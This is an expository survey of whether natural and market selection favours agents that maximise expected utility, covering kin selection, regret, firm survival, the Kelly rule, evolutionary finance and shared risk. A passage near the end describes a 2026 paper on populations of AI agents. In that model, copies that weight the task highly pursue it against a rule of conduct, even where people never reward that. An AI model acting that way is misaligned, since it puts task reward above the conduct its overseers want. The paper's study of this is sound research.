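One candidate utility function, found in biology textbooks, is an individual's own fitness plus its neighbours' fitness, weighted by how closely they are related to it. It does not work in general. In one example, two neighbours each reduce what the other gains from being active. If offspring rarely leave their patch, the level of activity that no mutant can invade is not one that both neighbours would choose if they maximised the textbook function. In another example, both would choose a level that mutants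 can invade. A more elaborate function, which averages an individual's fitness over cases where different numbers of neighbours act as it does, comes closer but also fails in general. Both fail because a successful strategy changes how many relatives its carriers later live among, whereas this number is fixed in both functions.

The match is exact under some conditions:

- If all offspring leave their patch, so that neighbours are unrelated, individuals behave as if they maximised their own fitness.
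- If family members interact before they disperse, and selection does not affect how related they are, individuals behave like *Homo moralis* with κ equal to their relatedness.
- If behaviour has only a slight effect on either fertility or survival, and none on migration, individuals behave as if they maximised a weighted sum of payoffs.

For two neighbours, this weighted sum is

(1 − λ)(1 − r)·π(x, y) + (1 − λ)r·π(x, x) + λ(1 − r)·[π(x, y) − π(y, x)]

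Here π is the material payoff, such as food, r is relatedness, and λ is how strongly neighbours compete for the same places. The individual gives some weight to its own payoff, some to the payoff it would get if its neighbour acted the same way, and some to its lead over the neighbour. If half of all offspring leave their patch and one adult on each patch dies at a time, r is 1/3 and λ is 1/7, which makes the weights about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.10.

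This argument is not circular, because its premises concern births, deaths and migration. The utility function is not trivial either, because an observer could work out r and λ from how the animals live and write the function down before seeing how they behave. But the conclusion covers only as-if maximisers, and it concerns their stability, not their origin.

*Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) argues that theory alone may never justify a universal claim that selection maximises something. It suggests that biologists might do better to find principles of this kind, which hold under stated conditions, and then show that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

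### Regret and expected payoff

In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) set up a contest between principles of choice across many different games instead of one. Some players value their own payoff, some the sum of both players' payoffs, some their lead over the other player, and some the avoidance of regret. Regret is the gap between what a player got and the most she could have got against the same move. Each of these four preferences comes in two types. One type treats the other player's two possible moves as equally likely, while the other assigns no probabilities and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. A computer matched the eight types with one another in thousands of two-player games with random payoffs from 0 to 10.

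For example, suppose that action X pays 7 or 1, depending on the partner's move, and action Y pays 2 or 4:

| Principle | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst payoff | 1 | 2 | Y |
| Smallest largest regret | 3 | 5 | X |
| Highest average payoff at even odds | 4 | 3 | X |

Galeazzi and Franke prove that when no player assigns probabilities, minimising the largest regret is the only stable principle among the four. In the simulations, players who used it averaged 6.63 against one another, while players who maximised their worst possible payoff averaged 6.46 against them. When all eight types competed, three survived: those who minimised their largest regret, those who minimised their average regret, and those who maximised their average payoff. With a small rate of mutation, they settled at about 28, 38 and 28 per cent of the population respectively.

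In these games the three surviving principles recommend the same actions, so the result does not show that regret beats expected utility. Galeazzi and Franke show that minimising average regret always amounts to maximising average payoff. Minimising the largest regret does too when the partner has only two moves and the odds are even. In the example, X beats Y by 5 against one move and loses by 3 against the other. A player who minimises the largest regret chooses X because 5 is more than 3, and X has the higher average for the same reason, so the two principles can differ only in how they break ties.

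The mutation rate explains why those who minimise average regret are the most common. If a mutation takes away their probabilities, they minimise their largest regret and do just as well. If it makes them care about payoffs instead of regret, they maximise their average payoff and also do just as well. But if someone who maximises average payoff loses her probabilities, she maximises her smallest payoff and has fewer offspring.

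Galeazzi and Franke's contest is therefore some evidence that selection favours behaviour that maximises expected payoff over a cautious rule that does not. The range of competitors is still narrow, because all of them compare the possible results of their actions, and none acts by reflex or copies its neighbours. Games with more moves would also be a harder test. Suppose the partner has a third move, against which X yields 1 and Y yields 4, and the player's own third move is worse than both X and Y. The largest regret is still 3 for X and 5 for Y, so a player who minimises the largest regret still chooses X. But if the partner's three moves are equally likely, X now averages 3 and Y averages 3.33, so an expected-payoff maximiser switches to Y.

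## Firms and investors under market selection

Economists argued about selection among firms long before they modelled contests between preferences, and their argument allowed for firms that never compare their options. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs, rather than by the calculations that textbook theory attributes to firms. Levallois (2008) writes in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* that historians place Armen Alchian's 1950 paper both at the end of the controversy that followed and at the start of a revival of evolutionary theories.

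### Survival without calculation

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, agreed with the critics that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot pick the most profitable action, because every action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. He thought economists could still predict which firms would survive. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed route.

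Alchian does not assume that firms are maximisers, and his conclusion is correspondingly modest. A firm needs positive profits to survive, and it can make them by being better than its actual rivals. Suppose three bakeries could each earn 10, but because of their habits they earn 3, 5 and 6. Competition may leave only the third, which still earns 6 when it could earn 10.

Long survival does not prove skill, because it can result from luck. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

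Alchian then adds imitation, which corresponds to heredity, and innovation, which corresponds to mutation. Firms may also innovate by accident when they copy others imperfectly. He also shows how standard predictions can hold even when no firm responds as predicted. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes the size of its workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per unit of capital.

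Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that selection by the market presupposes competition, and asked what generates competition if not entrepreneurs' pursuit of profit. If she was right, the argument assumes part of what it is supposed to replace. HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* reports Alchian's answer that Penrose had confused the profits firms intend with the profits they realise. This is a good answer about which firms survive, but it is less complete about which firms grow, since a profitable firm expands only if someone reinvests in it. A habit of reinvesting would be enough, but a model has to include that habit or something else with the same effect.

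### Friedman's claim and Koopmans's reply

In 1953 Milton Friedman used selection to defend the standard theory of the firm. He allowed the immediate cause of a firm's behaviour to be "anything at all", including habit and random chance. But he argued that firms whose behaviour happens to match the rational maximisation of returns will prosper and expand, while others will lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised expected returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) points out that this claim is much stronger than Alchian's, which was only that survivors would be better than their rivals.

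*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes a reply that Tjalling Koopmans made in 1957. If selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, Koopmans wrote, "then we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization". To ask how long selection takes, which firms it starts with and whether it ever settles down, an economist has to model the process rather than assume its supposed result.

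Sidney Winter criticised the selection argument from 1964 onwards. According to Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994), Winter tried in his 1964 critique to identify when selection would favour maximisers. In *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter described the selection argument as mostly an informal "crutch" for theories based on optimisation and equilibrium.

Market selection requires firms to keep behaving in the way that made them successful. Suppose that a market stall's capital grows by 10 per cent in a year when it chooses well and shrinks by 10 per cent when it chooses badly. If some stalls always choose well, the rest always choose badly, and each group starts with half of all capital, the good choosers hold 88 per cent after ten years. But if every stall chooses by tossing a coin each year, the largest stalls after ten years are merely the luckiest, and about half of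 them will choose badly in the eleventh. Selection therefore cannot preserve good choices that firms make by what Friedman calls "random chance".

Even a lasting habit may not stay profitable. Richard Nelson and Winter observed in 1982 that the ranking of decision rules by profitability can change with market conditions. A shop that always keeps large stocks does well while prices rise and badly when they fall. If prices have risen for twenty years, selection will have favoured shops with large stocks, but it will not have produced shopkeepers who would respond correctly to a fall.

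### Firms that grow from their own profits

Blume and Easley modelled the selection process, as Koopmans had asked. Each firm in their main model has one owner, who spends part of its revenue on herself and reinvests the rest. Firms cannot borrow, so the amount reinvested sets the scale on which they operate. Some firms maximise profit given their capital, and others follow different rules.

The first part of Friedman's claim holds in this model under certain conditions. Suppose two firms have the same technology and their owners are equally patient. If one maximises profit and the other always falls short of the maximum by at least some fixed proportion, the second firm's share of capital shrinks towards zero. But if the owners differ in patience, a patient owner can outlast an impatient one who runs a better firm, because the patient owner reinvests more.

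The second part, that standard equilibrium theory describes the long run, can fail even when every firm maximises profit. In one example, two firms use the same input to make two goods, say nuts and bolts. From each unit of input, the first firm makes 1 bolt and 0.1 nuts, and the second makes 0.001 bolts and 1 nut. Consumers want the goods together, and the further a parameter r falls below zero, the less they can make up for a shortage of one good with more of the other.

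If the bolt-maker has too much capital, it makes too many bolts, their price collapses and it loses money. In the next period it makes too few bolts, there are too many nuts and the nut-maker loses money. These swings die away when r is above −1.49. When r = −2, Blume and Easley's equations produce a permanent cycle in which the bolt-maker buys about 36 per cent of the input in one period and 79 per cent in the next, compared with 54 per cent in every period in competitive equilibrium.

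Adding two more firms makes the outcome worse. From one unit of input, the first newcomer makes 0.9 bolts and 0.15 nuts, and the second makes 0.3 bolts and 0.7 nuts. The original bolt-maker is unchanged, but the nut-maker now makes 0.05 bolts along with each nut. Both newcomers are inefficient. For example, giving 30 per cent of the input to the bolt-maker and the rest to the nut-maker yields 0.335 bolts and 0.73 nuts per unit, more of both goods than the second newcomer can make. Yet when the goods are complementary enough, only the two inefficient firms survive. Blume and Easley add that these two need not be maximisers. If the efficient firms merged, so that one owner divided the capital between them, they would drive out the inefficient firms.

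Blume and Easley also let investors fund any firm. If all investors predict returns correctly, none funds a firm that fails to maximise profit. Blume and Easley find this unsatisfying as a defence of selection, because firms that never operate cannot be selected against. If investors' expectations differ and they cannot insure against every risk, those with mistaken expectations may grow richer and keep funding firms that do not maximise profit.

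Every owner in the main model maximises her own utility over time and foresees prices perfectly. The model can therefore explain without circularity why profit-maximising firms displace others, but not why utility-maximising owners exist.

### How maximising profit can ruin a firm

The firms in those examples know what their returns will be. For firms whose earnings vary by chance, Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion from Friedman. In their model, a firm adds its earnings to a stock of capital, pays its investors and owner out of that stock, and fails if the stock runs out. Maximising profit here means maximising the expected total of all payouts, with later payouts counting for less.

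Each extra pound kept in the firm reduces the risk of failure but cannot be paid out. Because the return on additional capital falls as the firm grows, a profit maximiser pays out any capital above some level b*. Her capital therefore never rises above b*, and a long enough run of losses can always exhaust it. If every decade carries at least a 1 per cent chance of such a run, her chance of lasting n decades is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls towards zero. Dutta and Radner prove that she is certain to fail eventually.

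A more cautious owner may last forever. Suppose a firm's earnings average 10 a year with a variance of 100, and its owner pays out only 6 a year. On average its capital grows by 4 a year. If it starts with capital of 20 and its earnings fluctuate continuously, as in Dutta and Radner's model, its chance of ever failing is

e^(−2 × 4 × 20/100) ≈ 0.20

so it has an 80 per cent chance of never failing.

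Cautious firms also have to attract investors. Dutta and Radner show that they can if the best firms could earn more than the return investors demand, because the owner of such a firm can give up some profit and still offer investors enough. Suppose that each year investors fund ten profit maximisers, which last 30 years on average, and five cautious firms, which never fail. The number of maximisers settles at about 300, while the number of cautious firms rises by five a year and reaches 3,000 after 600 years.

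In Dutta and Radner's model, Friedman's argument holds only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Investors would then never need to accept less than the maximum return. An owner who hoards capital might lose control of her firm in a takeover, and Dutta and Radner leave open how much this would change the result.

This objection is strong against the claim that selection favours profit maximisers, but weaker against the claim that it favours maximisers of some kind, since an owner who cared only about her firm's survival would also be maximising a utility function. In this model, however, selection does not favour only such owners, because many payout habits give a firm some chance of lasting forever.

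### A betting market

In a betting market, we can calculate exactly which rule wins. Suppose the chance of rain each day is p = 0.6, and traders bet on whether it will rain. Each trader stakes all her wealth every day, dividing it between "rain" and "dry". The stakes form a pool, which the traders share in proportion to how much each bet on the actual weather.

Rule A bets 60 per cent of its wealth on rain and Rule B bets 80 per cent, and each bets the rest on dry. If A and B start with half the wealth each, 70 per cent of the pool is bet on rain, so each pound bet on rain returns 1/0.7 pounds if it rains.

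| Weather | Chance | A's share of wealth afterwards | B's share of wealth afterwards | Change in the ratio of A's wealth to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 43% | 57% | × 0.75 |
| Dry | 0.4 | 67% | 33% | × 2 |

To generalise, let a be the fraction that A puts on rain, b the fraction that B puts on rain, and q the fraction of the whole pool on rain. After rain, A's wealth is multiplied by a/q and B's by b/q. The q cancels, so the ratio of A's wealth to B's is multiplied by a/b. After a dry day it is multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). The logarithm of the ratio therefore changes on average by

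p·ln(a/b) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

One can write this as a difference between two distances. The relative entropy of a bet a from the true chance p is

D(p‖a) = p·ln(p/a) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − a))

It is zero when a = p and positive otherwise. Subtracting D(p‖a) from D(p‖b) removes the terms that contain only p and leaves the expression above, so

average change in ln(A's wealth / B's wealth) = D(p‖b) − D(p‖a)

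Here a = p, so D(p‖a) = 0, and D(p‖b) = 0.6·ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105. By the law of large numbers, A's wealth relative to B's therefore grows at a long-run rate of about 11 per cent per round, since e^0.105 ≈ 1.11. A loses ground to B on six days out of ten, but after 60 wet days and 40 dry ones, the ratio of A's wealth to B's is about 35,000 times its starting value.

The calculation assumes that A and B save the same share of their wealth. If A stakes 85 per cent of her wealth each day and spends the rest, while B stakes 95 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio also changes by ln(0.85/0.95) ≈ −0.111 per round. This slightly outweighs the 0.105 advantage A gets from betting better, so B eventually owns almost everything.

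### The Kelly rule

Betting in proportion to the true chances is known as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly of Bell Laboratories, who published it in 1956. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A trader who puts a fraction a on rain multiplies her wealth by a/q if it rains and by (1 − a)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. If she is too small to affect q, the part of her expected log wealth that she controls is

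p·ln(a) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − a)

At the maximum, p/a = (1 − p)/(1 − a), so a = p whatever the prices. The logarithm appears because wealth compounds from round to round, as population size does when all members share the same luck. This compounding is also why the rule belongs among selection theorems, which are general results about which agents selection favours.

Someone who always bets 60/40 because her grandmother did will earn the same returns as someone who chooses that split by maximising logarithmic utility. The first bettor therefore acts as if she had logarithmic utility, but her returns are no evidence that she has any utility function in her head.

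B's 80/20 bet also fits the description "as if maximising expected log wealth", for a trader who believes that the chance of rain is 80 per cent. Any fixed division between the two outcomes maximises expected log wealth under some belief, so "A maximises expected log wealth and B doesn't" is false if an observer may assign each trader whatever beliefs fit her bets. To give the claim content, the observer has to use the true chance of rain, which she can estimate from weather records.

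A trader with a single habit finds it harder to compete when the chances change. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.9 on half of all days and 0.3 on the other half, and a barometer shows which kind of day it is. If one trader bets according to the barometer and another always bets 60/40, the first trader's wealth grows by about 23 per cent per round relative to the second's. But a trader with two habits, one for each reading, would do as well as one who calculates each bet.

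Some true expected-utility maximisers do worse than traders who bet by habit. For example, a trader with little money might know that the chance of rain is 0.6 and care only about her expected wealth (she is risk-neutral). If 70 per cent of the pool is on rain, a pound bet on rain returns 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 on average, and a pound bet on dry returns 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. She therefore bets everything on dry and loses it all if it rains.

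If prices stayed the same for ten rounds, her expected wealth would grow nearly eighteenfold. But she would have only about a one in 9,500 chance of multiplying her money by 169,000, and would otherwise have nothing. Different prices might lead her to bet on rain instead, but while she stakes everything on one outcome, her chance of surviving ten rounds is at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. She is almost certain to be ruined, even though her preferences are consistent and her beliefs are correct. Selection in this market favours a particular way of betting, so maximising expected utility doesn't protect an investor whose utility function leads her to bet differently.

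### Traders who already maximise

Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied markets in which every trader maximises expected utility and chooses how much to save. Their main results are for complete markets, where traders can buy a claim to consumption in any future circumstances. Among equally patient traders in these markets, those whose beliefs are closest to the truth survive and the rest lose almost everything.

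The proof resembles the betting calculation. Let h be a history of t periods, such as a sequence of wet and dry days. A trader with discount factor β values consumption one period later at β times as much. She buys claims until their value to her is proportional to their price:

βᵗ × (her probability of h) × (her marginal utility of consumption after h) = k × (price of the claim)

Here k is a constant that depends on her wealth. Dividing one trader's equation by another's cancels the price. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is 1 divided by consumption, so the ratio of their consumption is proportional to the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If A puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and B puts it at 80 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio of A's consumption to B's again grows by 0.105 per period. If A's discount factor is 0.85 and B's is 0.95, B's greater patience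 again outweighs A's greater accuracy.

Other attitudes to risk change how quickly one trader wins, but not which one. If marginal utility is 1 divided by the square of consumption, for instance, A's consumption relative to B's grows at half the rate. Attitudes to risk mattered much more in the betting market because the bettors all saved the same fraction, whereas these traders adjust their saving. The proofs also assume that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which excludes the risk-neutral trader who stakes everything.

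These theorems are informative about whether markets reward accurate beliefs, but they cannot show that selection favours maximising utility, because they assume that every trader already does so. Even their conclusion about beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete, because mistaken beliefs may lead a trader to save more and so survive.

### Investors without utility functions

Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé took a different approach, which they call evolutionary finance. Their models represent each investor only by a rule for dividing wealth among assets, which might come from a utility function, a committee or a superstition. Prices depend on what all the investors buy, and assets pay random dividends. Investors whose assets pay high dividends relative to their price accumulate wealth.

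The successful rule generalises Kelly's. When dividends follow the same probabilities every period, an investor using the rule puts into each asset a share of wealth equal to that asset's expected share of all dividends. Suppose one of two assets pays 80 per cent of all dividends in wet years and 30 per cent in dry ones, and 60 per cent of years are wet. Its expected share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the investor puts 60 per cent of wealth into it.

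In 2002 Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé proved that, for assets lasting one period, an investor who uses this rule eventually gains all the wealth when competing against investors who use other fixed-proportion rules. In 2006 they proved that, for stocks that last indefinitely, a small investor who uses a different rule loses share of total wealth if everyone else uses this one. They also proved that if everyone uses some other rule, a suitable newcomer can gain share however little she starts with, so the result bears on how a rule can begin to spread as well as whether it is stable once established.

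These results avoid the charge of circularity more completely than those about traders who already maximise, because none of their premises is about preferences. They do assume that investors save at the same rate, and they establish only as-if maximisation. The restriction to fixed proportions also excludes a simple competitor, the trader who copies the market. Suppose such a trader holds a tenth of all wealth in the betting market and puts a fraction q of her money on rain whenever the others do. Rain multiplies her wealth by q/q and a dry day by (1 − q)/(1 − q), so she neither gains nor loses. She keeps her tenth while A takes almost all of B's wealth, although she has no belief about the weather and no utility function.

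## Deriving expected utility from population growth

Populations compound as wealth does, and a derivation about populations can start from even fewer assumptions than one based on a rule for investing. It needs only a list of types, the number of offspring that each type's members leave, and the arithmetic of growth. Nobody in such a model has preferences, so a utility function that appears in the conclusion cannot have been among the premises.

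### Independent risk

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, gave a derivation of this kind, and Robson and Robalino restate it for a large asexual population. Each type takes a particular option, and its offspring take the same one.

1. Each member of a type leaves a random number of offspring, with an average of m. One member's luck has no effect on another's.
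2. If the type has many members, good and bad luck cancel out, so the next generation is almost exactly m times as large.
3. After T generations, the type has grown by a factor of about mᵀ.
4. If another type has a lower average, n, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of m/n each generation. The type with the highest average therefore ends up as almost the whole population.

To get from offspring to food, let f(r) be the expected number of offspring from an amount r of food. An option that yields r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂ and so on then leaves an average of

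p₁f(r₁) + p₂f(r₂) + …

This is the formula for expected utility, with f in place of u. Selection favours the type that chooses as if f were its utility function.

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, considers an animal that can forage safely for 5 units of food, or take a risk and get 1 or 9 with equal chances. Both options average 5 units. But suppose the number of offspring is the square root of the amount of food, so that each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last. The safe forager then leaves √5, or about 2.24 offspring, and the risky one leaves an average of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The ratio of safe foragers to risky ones grows by about 12 per cent per generation, so most of the animals will eventually be risk-averse about food.

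Independence is the most controversial of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and here it follows from averaging. Suppose that option A leaves 2.5 offspring on average and option B leaves 2.2. Now suppose that each individual tosses a coin and, on tails, gets a third option instead, which leaves 1. The averages fall to 1.75 and 1.6, but A stays ahead because the third option adds the same 0.5 to both. The other axioms hold because every option has a single average, averages can be ranked, and they change smoothly as the probabilities change.

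The function f is the biological utility function from Robson's bandit model, and a biologist can measure it in advance. As in that model, the conclusion applies only to as-if maximisers, since a forager that heads for the safe patch by reflex also leaves 2.24 offspring. The argument also needs a large population. Okasha reports a formula by the biologist John Gillespie that penalises variable offspring numbers even when risks are independent, though the penalty shrinks as the population grows.

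### Shared risk

Suppose the members of a species breed once, in spring, and then die. Each nests either on high ground, which yields 2.2 offspring, or beside a river, which yields 4 or 1 with equal probability. If a predator raids half the riverside nests at random, the risk is idiosyncratic, and riverside nesters average 2.5 offspring. After two generations, a thousand riverside nesters become 6,250, while a thousand high-ground nesters become 4,840.

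If the danger is a flood, the risk is aggregate, because all riverside nesters leave 4 offspring in a dry spring and all leave 1 in a wet one. After T springs, of which D were dry, their numbers have grown by a factor of 4ᴰ × 1ᵀ⁻ᴰ. The average growth per generation, in logarithms, is

(D/T)·ln 4 + ((T − D)/T)·ln 1

As T increases, D/T approaches 1/2 and the expression approaches ½·ln 4 + ½·ln 1 = ln 2. In the long run, then, riverside nesters only double each generation. Their growth factor is the geometric mean of 4 and 1, which is √(4 × 1) = 2, not the arithmetic mean, which is 2.5.

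A third type, in which a share x of members nest by the river, can outgrow both. It averages 2.2 + 1.8x offspring in a dry spring and 2.2 − 1.2x in a wet one. Its long-run growth is highest when the product of these two numbers, 4.84 + 1.32x − 2.16x², is highest, at x = 1.32/4.32, or about 31 per cent.

| Type | Offspring in a dry spring | Offspring in a wet spring | 1,000 nesters become, after one of each | Long-run growth factor |
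|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on high ground | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4,840 | 2.20 |
| All by the river | 4 | 1 | 4,000 | 2.00 |
| 31 per cent by the river | 2.75 | 1.83 | 5,042 | 2.25 |

The expected number of riverside nesters is still the highest of the three, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. Over two springs, a thousand of them become 16,000, 4,000, 4,000 or 1,000, with equal probability. The average is 6,250, yet they overtake the high-ground nesters only if both springs are dry. Over 100 springs, they need at least 57 dry ones to be ahead, and the chance of that is about 10 per cent. Over 1,000 springs, their chance of being ahead is less than one in 100,000. The average stays high because of a few sequences with very many dry springs, which will almost certainly not occur.

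A rare disaster that strikes a whole population can lower its long-run growth by more than it raises each individual's chance of dying. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that only 3 per cent of the population survive. This adds about one percentage point to an individual's yearly chance of dying, but it lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 points, since 0.01 × ln 0.03 ≈ −0.035. Robson and Robalino cite genetic evidence that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 a little under a million years ago. This suggests that shared disasters mattered, although the population apparently stayed that small for some 100,000 years, whereas the calculation assumes brief, independent shocks.

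### The lineage as the maximiser

The winning growth factor of 2.25 describes the lineage, meaning everyone who inherits the type, and not any individual nester. An individual has 2.2 offspring, or 4, or 1. The lineage has members in each place, so it grows by a factor of 2.75 in dry springs and 1.83 in wet ones. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its growth factor.

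Its members do not behave like expected-utility maximisers with utilities over their own offspring. Suppose each member nests by the river with probability 0.31. Preferring this gamble to either site would not fit expected utility theory, as with *Homo moralis*. If the two sites have the same expected utility for her, a probability of 0.31 is no better or worse than 0 or 1.

The members do not have to randomise. The lineage grows just as fast if 31 per cent of eggs hatch early, for reasons unrelated to the weather, and early hatchers always nest by the river while the others always nest elsewhere. This requires only two reflexes and a difference in hatching time.

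Some economists have nonetheless proposed the logarithm as the individual's utility function. Sinn (2003), in *Weber’s Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that any population with a different risk preference will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility. Okasha objects that this holds only when all risk is aggregate. Even then, the result depends on which types are competing. A nester whose utility is the logarithm of her own number of offspring has an expected utility of ½·ln 4 + ½·ln 1 ≈ 0.69 from the river and ln 2.2 ≈ 0.79 from high ground. She therefore always chooses high ground, and the mixed type outgrows her descendants.

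When a gamble combines both kinds of risk, the long-run growth of a type is

p(s₁)·ln r(s₁) + p(s₂)·ln r(s₂) + …

where p(s) is the chance of a shared state s, such as a wet spring, and r(s) is the average number of offspring that members leave in that state. Robson shows that this can lead selection to favour a gamble that looks plainly worse to the individual. In an example of his that Okasha discusses, one option gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, on a single coin toss. With the other, each individual tosses a coin and gets 8.5 or 1. For each individual taken alone, the first option is better, because it offers the same chance of a larger prize and the same worst case. In the long run, though, the first type grows by a factor of √9 = 3 per generation and the second by (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75.

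### Counting offspring relative to others

In 2001 the economist Philip Curry showed how to recover expected utility for individuals, drawing on work by the biologists Alan Grafen and John McNamara. An individual's utility has to be the number of her offspring divided by the average number in the population. One extra offspring is then worth more in a bad year, when others have few.

This works for the nesters. Where 31 per cent nest by the river, the population averages 2.75 offspring in dry springs and 1.83 in wet ones, and an individual's expected utility is

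river: ½ × 4/2.75 + ½ × 1/1.83 ≈ 1

high ground: ½ × 2.2/2.75 + ½ × 2.2/1.83 ≈ 1

She is therefore indifferent. If half the population nested by the river, the two figures would be 0.96 and 1.04, so she would prefer high ground. If nobody nested there, she would prefer the river. A population of individuals with this utility function would tend towards the same 31 per cent, although the function does not determine where any one of them should nest once the population reaches that proportion.

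So Robson finds that selection violates expected utility and Curry finds that it does not, even though they agree about which types grow. Okasha traces the difference to what each counts as an outcome. Robson uses an organism's number of offspring, while Curry uses that number relative to everyone else's. The same choice of domain decided whether the forager with three foods was consistent. Okasha points out that tracking relative numbers would be very demanding and probably impossible for most organisms. He therefore concludes that selection may well have produced creatures that care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and that violate expected utility as a result.

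### Brennan and Lo's model

A model without utility functions can still produce some familiar patterns of choice. In *The Origin of Behavior*, Brennan and Lo (2011) define a type by a single number, the probability f that its members choose action a over action b. The types range from f = 0 to f = 1, so they include both fixed reflexes and every degree of randomising. Brennan and Lo stress that their results do not require a central nervous system.

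In their main example, action *a* yields 3 offspring 60 per cent of the time and none otherwise, while *b* yields 3 exactly when *a* yields none. Everyone in a generation faces the same conditions. An individual who always chooses *a* leaves 1.8 offspring on average, more than with any other rule. But her type dies out the first time *a* yields none, and its chance of lasting twenty generations is about one in 27,000. The fastest-growing type chooses *a* 60 per cent of the time. Its members average 1.56 offspring, but it never dies out, and by the same arithmetic as the Kelly rule, it grows in the long run by a factor of 3 × 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 ≈ 1.53 per generation.

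Brennan and Lo also prove that randomising is best when the ratio of a's offspring to b's and the ratio of b's to a's both average more than 1. For the nesters these averages are 1.14 and 1.375, so randomising is best. If high ground yielded more than 2.5 offspring, the best type would always nest there, and if it yielded fewer than 1.6, the best type would always choose the river.

Brennan and Lo connect the model with probability matching, a habit that has long puzzled economists. People guessing the tosses of a biased coin tend to guess heads about as often as heads comes up, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the likelier side. Ants, bees, fish, pigeons and monkeys behave similarly, which Brennan and Lo take as a sign of an ancient origin. The evidence is suggestive at best. Exact matching is optimal only in special cases. The nesters, for example, face dry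 springs half the time but do best with 31 per cent by the river. A wrong guess in a laboratory also poses no shared danger to the guesser's relatives, so the behaviour would have to be a habit carried over from other circumstances. Someone searching for a pattern in the tosses might also guess in much the same way.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to populations of AI agents. Each copy of an agent can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment rewards every copy that completes the task in 80 per cent of generations, and every copy that follows the rule in the other 20 per cent. Rewarded copies are copied again, and the rest disappear. A copy that always completes its task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but its lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. In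 the lineage that grows fastest, 80 per cent of copies complete the task and 20 per cent follow the rule, although a copy then succeeds on average only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. With a 90 to 10 split, the lineage would grow about 4 per cent more slowly per generation.

The paper compares this with an agent that gives fixed weights to the task and to conduct, the model's closest equivalent to an ordinary utility function. If the task has any positive weight, raising its value enough makes the agent almost certain to pursue it, even in situations where people never reward that. An agent that instead counts how often each action has been rewarded in each situation comes to match the environment's frequencies. Brennan and colleagues note that this amounts to alignment only if the environment rewards good conduct. The 80/20 result also depends on shared conditions and all-or-nothing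 copying. If a mistaken copy sometimes survives, the optimal division can change.

### Does shared risk matter in practice?

In the models so far, everyone reproduces at once and then dies. Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes showed in 2013 that shared risk can become harmless when time is continuous. Suppose that a population grows at a rate of r₁ in one state of the environment and r₂ in the other, and spends half its time in each. If T₁ is the time spent in the first state, the population has grown by a factor of

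e^(r₁T₁) × e^(r₂(T − T₁))

by time T. Its long-run growth rate is therefore (r₁ + r₂)/2, an ordinary average. A population whose rate switches between 1 and 3 per cent a year does exactly as well as one that grows steadily at 2 per cent.

This is because no single moment contributes much to growth. Fan, Tao and Li (2022), in *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference*, reach a similar result with separate generations. In their model, a gamble determines only a fraction w of fitness, and a fixed baseline makes up the rest. If the baseline is 1 and the nest site determines a tenth of fitness, high ground gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.12. The river gives 1.3 without a flood and 1.0 with one, a geometric mean of 1.14, so riverside nesters grow faster even though every flood hits them all. In this example the river is better whenever w is below 5/12, or about 42 per cent, so shared risk reverses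 the ranking only when a large part of a lifetime's reproduction depends on the nest site.

Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson pointed out in a 2019 reply to Robatto and Szentes that the continuous-time result assumes fertility and mortality are the same at every age, so that a newborn can reproduce immediately. If either depends on age, the difference between the two kinds of risk generally returns. If everyone reproduces at one particular age, the difference is essentially as large as in a model with separate generations. Selection usually, but not always, favours idiosyncratic risk. Humans take well over a decade to mature, which supports Robson and Samuelson's assumption of age dependence, but Robson and Robalino accept that theory alone cannot settle the matter.

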